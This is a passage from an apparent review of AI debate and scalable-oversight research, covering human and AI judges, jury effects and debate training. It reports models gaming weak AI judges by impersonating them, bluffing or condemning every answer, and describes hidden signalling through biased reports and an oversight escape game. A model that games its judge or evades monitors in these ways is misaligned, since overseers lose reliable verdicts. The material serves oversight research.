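Judges' confidence helped indicate which verdicts to trust after a debate. In the combined data from the debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. A developer could therefore train only on the confident verdicts, though about one in four would still be wrong.

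Voting did better than single judges. After the experiment, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gave 47 correct group verdicts, compared with 45 for a simple majority, a difference too small to show much about which rule is better. In groups where most members had the false general belief, weighting the votes raised the share of correct verdicts from 19% to 44%. Individuals who held that belief were also wrong more often than right.

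Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. People who talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate went from 63.0% correct to 62.2%. Those who discussed the debate with two AI models, one on each side, rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people had already seen the best arguments on both sides.

### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models, most of them weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tests. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

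The researchers then instructed AI judges to imitate the people in the experiment by holding either the true or the false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 follow its instructions more closely. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was told to hold the true belief, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was told to hold the false one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate instead raised overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. The instructions may have confused the models, which had to answer from an assigned viewpoint but also abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

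People gained more from debate than most of these models did, but they ended up far less accurate. The larger models had probably picked up most of the facts in training, so the debates added little. Asking GPT-5.2 directly would have been a much better way to find out which statements were true than showing a person a debate. The experiment is informative about people only because they didn't know the answers.

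Panels of AI judges were prone to conformity. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that alone held the wrong answer. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three, although discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

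### Judging an answer one has already seen

Carro's participants didn't know which statement Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen. In practice, an overseer often knows what the AI has concluded, and may have good reason to think it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

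In an influential 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues suspected that these people had often just given their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't.

This strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions, and a model gets 70% right, including 70% of the ones she doesn't know. If she copies the model on those, she gets

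$$0.30+0.70\times0.70=0.79,$$

or 79%, which beats the model. It also easily beats the 47.5% she would get by guessing on the questions she doesn't know. She never has to judge any of the model's arguments. If the questions become so hard that she doesn't know any of the answers, the pair does exactly as well as the model and she contributes nothing.

The transcripts fit this explanation for the factual questions. In 399 conversations, people who answered correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, and people who answered incorrectly sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. People presumably asked more about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that talking to the model made them less accurate. The researchers found no such pattern on questions about long stories. People had five minutes per story and could rarely have known the answer without help, so the strategy doesn't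 explain the earlier success on those questions.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered four difficult questions each, with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people could have matched that score by always agreeing with it. People who consulted the model were right 69% of the time. Another group also read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers, and was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

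In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better tools. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model was usually right but not always. Half of the participants also got six questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research.

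The guided group got 73% right and the other group 74%, a difference that may well be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so two weeks or more of careful checking produced about the same accuracy as always agreeing with it. The guidance was also poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

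The most worrying result is that online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose GPT-4 is 75% likely to be right, and research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. A participant who finds nothing should raise her estimate to

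$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25\times0.8}\approx 0.79.$$

If she exposes an error, her estimate should drop to zero. Her final estimate would then average about 63% over all the wrong answers, down from the 75% she started with. Research should make a well-calibrated person less confident in wrong answers on average, even if most of her searches fail, but the participants became more confident in them.

The judges' research had some value, because they moved less strongly towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. A judge who checks a few steps of an obfuscated argument faces a similar difficulty.

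### Why people did better in Carro's experiment

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different baselines. Carro's consultant argued for a false statement half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right 50% of the time. Recchia's participants saw the answer that the model itself preferred, a setup called *open consultancy*, and agreeing with it was a much better strategy. When their paper appeared, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with another oversight method than with open consultancy by a frontier model.

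Researchers have not yet shown that debate gives people better answers than they could get by asking the AI directly, and Carro's experiment doesn't change that. People who read Claude Opus 4.5's debates reached 57.6% accuracy. Several weaker models were right about 85% to 93% of the time on the same statements before any debate, so Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have done at least as well if participants had simply asked it. These results don't justify trusting an AI's own answer in general. Overseers need debate for cases in which the AI may have a reason to mislead them, and an honest adviser's accuracy is little evidence about those cases.

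Having debaters oppose each other may also have helped Carro's judges. The freelancers had to find the evidence against GPT-4 themselves, in fields where they hardly knew what to search for. A reader of the supersonic debate learned about Concorde because mentioning it helped one debater's case. In Recchia's preliminary experiment, some participants read arguments for both answers, which gave them something like opposing debaters. They came closer to matching the model than participants who only consulted it. But each argument was a single turn long, so the debaters never replied to each other.

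The questions also differed. Deciding whether a court would admit hearsay requires applying several rules and exceptions to the facts, whereas most of the statements in Carro's study are about whether something happened. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simple in structure and that this limits how far the results apply to complex work. Debate over a research paper would be more like the hearsay question, and an overseer would probably know which conclusion the AI favoured.

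### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

If most people trust a confident AI too much, asking more people won't help. In 2025, researchers at AISI proposed a debate rule for dealing with such systematic errors without having to know in advance where they are.

They assume that people are wrong about only a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. If $\mu$ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

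$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[\text{people are wrong about } x]\le\varepsilon.$$

Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it, as before. Bob may now also choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions under $\mu$. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with anything he likes.

Suppose people consistently underestimate how often countries retaliate against tariffs, and Alice uses this error to defend a false forecast. An honest Bob can defeat her argument by replacing people's answers about retaliation with correct ones. But a dishonest Bob can overrule correct answers, so to defend a true claim, Alice needs an argument that would still hold whichever small set of answers he replaced. If both have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists. As with the rules for stable arguments, this safeguard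 against false claims also prevents Alice from successfully defending some true ones.

Bob can't write out his whole set, because there are far too many possible questions. The researchers suggest saving a copy of him early in the debate, as in cross-examination. Each time a question comes up, the judge asks the copy whether it would overrule people there, then resets it. To check that Bob isn't overruling people on too many questions, the judge tests the copy on a random sample from $\mu$. However, the copy has to decide without seeing where the debate goes, so Bob must have thought a great deal through in advance.

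Choosing $\mu$ is a harder problem. It could describe the questions people ordinarily answer, but trained debaters may lead the judge to very different ones. If people are right about 99% of ordinary questions, but nearly all the questions that real debates end on belong to the other 1%, the assumption would be true but would provide no information about the answers that decide debates. Alternatively, $\mu$ could describe the questions that trained debaters do reach. Developers can observe those, but they would have to assume that people answer almost all of them correctly, and a dishonest debater has a strong incentive to find questions that people get wrong.

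A reader of the proposal raised another problem with a broad $\mu$. Any single dispute involves only a tiny share of all questions. If $\mu$ covers a million equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, Bob may overrule 10,000 of them. A dispute about one tariff might depend on only 50, so he could overrule all 50 and win regardless of the truth. Bob could target those questions because the proposed steps let him hear the topic before the judge saves his copy. A narrower $\mu$ would stop him, but it again means counting errors among the questions the debaters choose.

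Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ directly either, because many of the questions have no independent answer to check judges against. The researchers say that larger teams of experts with more time could give better answers to a sample of the questions, which would show roughly how often ordinary judges are wrong. Alternatively, developers could increase $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making useful progress and then reduce it slightly. That would give Bob about as much power as he could have without stopping progress, but it might still be too little to correct people's errors.

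### Juries and errors that people share

*Judge hacking* means winning a verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debate is vulnerable to judge hacking because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes a partial remedy called *debate-by-jury*, in which several people judge each debate.

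A simple calculation shows when a jury helps. In each column of the table, jurors vote independently and the majority decides. In the first column of results, every juror has a 60% chance of being right about every question. In the next, jurors also average 60%, but the questions vary. Half are easy, and each juror is right about them 90% of the time, while the other half are misleading, and each juror is right about them only 30% of the time. The last column assumes that a debater always steers towards the misleading questions.

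| Jurors | All questions equally hard | Half easy, half misleading | Only misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 65% | 59% | 22% |
| 11 | 75% | 54% | 8% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | almost 0% |

Larger juries help when jurors' errors are random but make things worse when most jurors make the same mistake, as Voudouris warns. An experiment on typical questions could also be misleading, because the first two columns look identical with a single judge.

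Carro and colleagues found that votes by three people were right more often than single judges, but groups in which most members started with the false belief usually stayed wrong. Adding more copies of the same AI model to a panel didn't help. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds might make their errors less similar, but they would all read the same debate, so a false argument that persuades nearly everybody would probably persuade them too. Carro and colleagues tested fixed pairs of statements, so their juries never faced a debater who could search for such an argument.

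AI systems may also be getting better at finding persuasive arguments. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues, in which larger and more capable Claude models were more persuasive. In the hidden-text debates, extra persuasiveness helped the judges, presumably because the honest debater could use it too and had quotations to back it up. It is much less clear whether it would help them where there is nothing to quote. Nobody had trained Carro's debaters to win, so the results don't show how people would do against a debater that had learned from thousands of earlier judges which mistakes people make.

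### True statements that lead the judge astray

A judge can also reach the right verdict but form a false impression of something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge has 40 serious defects, 30 from its design and 10 from neglected maintenance, and any five are enough to prove it unsafe. Alice wants the judge to blame the maintenance company, so she presents five maintenance defects. Everything she says is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge may well conclude that the company caused the danger.

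Bob has no reason to correct this impression, because he is arguing that the bridge is safe and mentioning 30 more defects would ruin his case. The usual defence of debate, that an opponent gains by exposing whatever is misleading, works only when the misleading point affects the verdict. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater could also combine true statements, but they led to a wrong answer, so the honest debater had a motive to object.

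In the paper, Holland, Zhu and Xue studied this freedom in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice reports a probability at each step. Alice and Bob both estimate from samples, so Bob has to tolerate small differences between her reports and his estimates. Alice can use this tolerance to signal the answer to a hidden question $Q$ that the judge never asked, such as whether a particular person neglected the bridge. She makes every report slightly too high if the answer is yes and slightly too low if it is no.

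The transcript can reveal more about $Q$ as $\Delta^2T$ increases, until it reveals everything. Here $\Delta$ is the size of Alice's bias and $T$ is the number of steps. With the protocol's constants and the sensitivity $K=1$, Alice can shift her reports by almost 0.04 percentage points with hardly any effect on her chance of winning. If each step would otherwise be a fair coin toss, a reader could guess $Q$ correctly about 80% of the time by counting the results of a million steps, and more than 99% of the time after ten million.

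These results are about information and don't show that anyone would be misled. A human judge would not notice a shift of 0.04 percentage points, and what Alice reveals about $Q$ may be true. The bridge example is closer to a practical concern, but the theorems don't cover how a judge would interpret it. The researchers do cite an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026), in which language models manipulated beliefs by selecting and arranging evidence, without relying on direct falsehoods.

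To counter the numerical signal, they also propose letting Bob challenge Alice if her reports have leaned in one direction over the last $W$ steps, even if each report is close enough by itself. With $W=10{,}000$, the judge can detect a steady bias of about 0.007 percentage points. An honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least three times in five, while an Alice with that bias wins at most once in 150. Sending the same signal with a smaller bias would take her about 39 times as many steps. But the judge has to check 10,000 probabilities instead of one whenever Bob makes such a challenge. The check also requires a correct value to compare each report with, and there is no correct answer to which five of the 40 defects Alice ought to mention.

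## Weaker AI models as judges, in tests and in training

Training a model through debate requires a verdict on every attempt the model makes, far more than people could supply, so researchers usually use a weaker AI model as the judge. Even without any training, one set of tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) took about five million calls to language models.

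A model may also end up as the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a human. In the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to have each generation of AI systems reward the next. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (fragments of words), which nobody could read quickly enough. People would instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

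A weaker model is a limited substitute for a human judge. It has usually learned from much the same data as the debaters, so it may share their mistakes and follow their arguments more easily than a person would. It also has different weaknesses from a person. In one of the experiments below, a model learned to fool its judge by writing as if it were the judge, which would presumably not work on many people. In Carro and colleagues' study, the same debates affected people and AI judges quite differently. Experiments with model judges are therefore good evidence about training with model judges, but weaker evidence about people.

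### Early tests without training

Before anyone paired weak judges with strong debaters, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to help human judges by pointing out flaws in summaries. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who never gives orders, and the summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should identify the setting as a video game, since the king is a Minecraft character. People who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. They also found planted flaws 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

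Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their critiques also improved, on the whole by enough to keep up. Saunders and colleagues then compared how well a model could tell whether an answer had a flaw with how well it could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities narrowed as models grew. The models may therefore have detected flaws they didn't describe, which would be a small, measurable case of Christiano's inaccessible information. McAleese and colleagues followed in 2024 with critics for computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises both studies as showing that critics help people find flaws but sometimes invent problems.

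In most earlier debate experiments, the judge could not see a text that the debaters had read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested judges that saw everything the debaters saw but were less capable. They took 128 two-option questions from each of nine collections, which covered subjects including mathematics, logic and science, and had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate them before judges that included three weaker models.

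Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy was a weak baseline, as the researchers acknowledge. A judge who answers without help is a stronger one. Compared with that, debate helped every judge except the weakest when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, although giving the judge the text helped more. When there was no such text, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and the small model Gemma 7B did worse.

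Kenton and colleagues also studied consultants who argued for the answer they preferred, which was right on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges found these consultants about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. A developer who used such verdicts as rewards would train the model to keep its existing mistakes. When an opponent argued back, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

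### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 study by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, gives the most useful account of when a critic improves a weaker model's verdicts. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a computer can check. A proposer solves the problem, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither debater has to defend a view it doesn't hold, so consultancy is a fairer comparison here than in most earlier work.

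They scored judges with a measure called *macro-F1*, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", one calculates

$$F_1=\frac{2h}{2h+f+m},$$

where $h$ is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, $f$ the number of times it wrongly gave it, and $m$ the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 75%, but its $F_1$ for "incorrect" is zero, and its macro-F1 is only 43%. A judge who accepts 65 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 73%.

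| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
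| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the three pairings that benefited, the judges worked through the problem themselves whether or not there was a critic. In the other two, they worked through it much less often when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The critics in those two pairings were also hardly better, or slightly worse, than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

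Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, a critic reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. To show that a solution was wrong, a critic could point to something definite, such as an input on which the program fails. Accepting wrong solutions is the better error to reduce in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

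Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals. Narrowing the dispute step by step doesn't seem to have been necessary here, since a critic who names the failing input has already narrowed it.

The judges who benefited ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so one could have just used the critic's answers. A judge is useful because the critic might lie, but no one had rewarded these critics for winning, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object. The experiment therefore can't show how well the judges would have handled a critic who made things up.

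Five pairings are also too few to separate the possible explanations. The three that benefited were the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added a set of mathematics problems and instead described the condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge. This explanation fits the five original pairings about as well as the gap between critic and judge does. The two explanations imply different choices for a developer whose judge is capable but whose critic is no better than the judge.

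### What a growing gap does to a chain of overseers

The gap in ability is fixed in each of those pairings. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome changes with the size of the gap. They had many language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. One was debate, with the judge as overseer. The others were the party game Mafia, a search for hidden malicious behaviour in code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developer.

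They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. An overseer with score $E_G$ beats an opponent with score $E_H$ with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A player who is 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues took each model's general score from a public ranking of chatbots. Each model also has two scores for each game, one for how well it oversees and one for how well it evades oversight.

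Debate looked promising in one respect. More capable models were better judges, but they were not more successful at misleading a judge. With malicious code it was the other way round, and stronger attackers gained more than stronger inspectors. (They didn't hide the malicious part any better. They were just more likely to write something that worked.)

From these scores, Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 general points ahead. The success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape game, and they fall as the gap widens. Most of debate's lead comes from chance, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates but would hardly ever win the other games.

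These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Iterated amplification relies on a similar idea. A chain makes each step of oversight easier but adds more steps that can fail, and every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent ten times out of eleven, each point of general ability adds one point to both skills, and the final system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer.

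| Links in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all of them hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four links are best in this example, and the chain still fails two times out of three. If the opponent has the advantage when both sides are equally capable, the calculations suggest that a single step is best. Recursion can therefore only extend an advantage that the overseer already has.

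Engels and colleagues calculated the chains from single games without running a full chain, multiplying the chances as though the links were independent. In a real chain, a model that had evaded its overseer would become the next overseer, and might let its successor through on purpose. The models were also only prompted to behave badly. On the other hand, a developer can check a model many times before trusting it, so losing one game need not mean losing control of a system.

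### A model that learned to impersonate its judge

Unlike training, these tests don't push the debaters to find the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first significant gain from training debaters. The debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see, and half the time they had to defend the wrong answer. This setup left open whether training through debate improves the model's own answers, which is what a developer wants from it.

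Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the version of RLHF in which an AI model supplies the ratings. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

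One model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who reads it and writes a short critique. The judge reads both, without seeing the true answer, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first response. In the unopposed baseline, the judge votes on Alice's solution without a critique. A third version rewards Alice according to the true answers, which shows roughly how much she could have learned.

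| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Fell, while the reward kept rising |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| The true answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The unopposed model learned to fool its judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or from Bob, who didn't exist in that version. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The model also used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared that problems were flawed. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

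With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as at the start. Peak accuracy rose by about two points, or 45% of the gap between the baseline and the version with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying high, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when it has peaked, so a method that depends on stopping at the peak is not much use.

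The two-point gain is also less certain than it looks. It comes from comparing three baseline runs with four debate runs, and there was only one run with true answers. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate may have only delayed the hacking. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so she learned more slowly, including how to hack. But her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Alice and Bob didn't consistently beat earlier ones, so she seems to have stopped changing much. That makes it more likely that debate prevented the hacking, but a comparison with a baseline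 trained for longer at the same low rate would be better evidence.

Two other attempts to help the judge failed. Showing it a pair of solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking. Requiring Alice to write her solution as numbered steps of limited length also led to faster hacking, and it lowered her peak accuracy. This second result conflicts with the expectation that explicit steps make work easier to check. The researchers suspect that the format took up effort Alice needed for the mathematics.

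### The critic's turn to cheat

Bob also learned to cheat by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of his critiques, they grew longer and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it, kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, hacking the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

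Even with the limit, Bob's critiques were not impressive. Some pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, and some used bold type and capital letters. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did. He was instructed to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, but he got no reward when Alice won. Training therefore overrode the instructions, and he behaved the same way as a Bob instructed to attack.

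Training also overrode the researchers' instruction to give wrong answers. Alice at first obeyed it, sometimes clumsily writing that she was supposed to be wrong, but with further training she reached much the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that has acquired a hidden goal in training might not give it up so easily.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They don't mind if he lies, as long as Alice's solutions improve. That position is consistent, but it abandons Irving and colleagues' original hope that both debaters would do best by telling the truth. Here, Bob's role is to put pressure on Alice, and a person reading the transcript would learn little from his half. The word limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error he has found,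 if the explanation takes 300 words.

In a side experiment, the researchers trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. So Bob could recognise errors better than he could convince the judge of them. The obstacle might be that the judge is hard to persuade or that its verdicts are noisy, but the researchers don't know which.

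Further rounds of debate helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The unopposed model hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it more, leaving her nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and a single critique. With the stronger judge, the rebuttal had added nothing, which matches what Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in tests without training. The debates were still poor examples of reasoning, because Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and Alice replied in capitals.

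### Better solutions from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2026, with a less reassuring result. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, and with this judge it rose more when there was a critic. But in the longer version of the game, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after the first 50 steps of training, because the critic had learned to condemn everything harshly. The critic would also agree with a solution in its first turn and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

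Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between their rewards matter. Suppose the critic's tirades make the judge reject 90% of correct solutions and 98% of incorrect ones. A correct solution then earns five times as much reward on average as an incorrect one, and the proposer still learns to be correct. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, all attempts get the same reward and the proposer stops learning.

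Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the task. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems it was given, so it had little left to learn. To make room for improvement, Wells and colleagues limited each turn to 768 tokens, including the model's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, larger models and a judge that started out much closer to the debaters in ability, and they let the debaters reason at length in private. Another difference is that they limited Bob's visible critique to 150 words.

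The two experiments agree more closely about the critics than their headline results suggest. Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of hacking before they introduced the word limit. Wells and colleagues also trained with a judge as capable as the debaters, and the same trend appeared more slowly. Their gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than the hacking, because their published curves come from a single run of each version and they spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison.

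The experimental results conflict on whether the critic has to learn. Kenton and colleagues tried critics that stayed fixed during training, and did no better than without a critic. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many responses and keeping those that the judge liked best. In their tests, improving both the proposer and the critic worked about as well as improving only the proposer. Selection of this kind can find only responses that the model already gives occasionally, whereas training can build up new tricks over thousands of steps. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough for selection but useless in training. If a fixed critic turned out to be enough, developers could avoid most of the trouble with Bob.

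### Criticising the criticism

Another way to keep a critic honest is to check its criticisms. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, with a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A correct final answer doesn't show that a proof is sound, and many problems have no final answer, so they needed a model that could judge the reasoning.

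They began with a *verifier*, which lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs. But if a proof deserved 0, the verifier could still receive the full reward by giving it 0 for a flaw that didn't exist.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to read the verifier's report and judge whether the flaws are real and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied examples for this as well. The verifier's reward became

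$$R=(1-|s'-s|)\times m,$$

where $s'$ is its score for the proof, $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $m$ is the quality of its report according to the meta-verifier. A correct score with an imaginary flaw now earns nothing. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Since the meta-verifier measured that quality and had also supplied the reward, some of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier likes.

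The model that writes proofs also has to assess them. Its reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the assessment. It gets 0 for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose flaws it explains correctly, and 1 for a sound proof that it rates as sound. Before this, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes in them.

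The two levels of criticism eventually replaced the mathematicians. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many independent reports, and the meta-verifier checked each report that found a flaw several times. A proof got a low score if these checks upheld enough of the reports, and a perfect score if no report found a genuine flaw. In unclear cases, the researchers discarded the proof or asked an expert. This process produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement. The verifier learned from these labels, so, unlike the judge at Google DeepMind, it kept improving along with the model it assessed.

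The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's own grading.

This is recursion in practice, though only two levels deep. It works because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, as Shao and colleagues point out. Unlike Bob, the critic is rewarded for being right, so someone has to know what is right, at least at the start. The side experiment in which Bob learned quickly from true answers is consistent with this.

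The automatic labels depend on the assumption that the checks would find any flaw. In its most demanding searches, the model accepted a proof once it had passed 64 checks. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 of them will find it about 96% of the time. But if the model can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, all 64 checks will miss it, and the model trained on the resulting label may miss it too. This risk is modest for competition proofs, which people can check in full, but an obfuscated argument would pass all 64 checks.

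### From mathematics to fuzzy tasks

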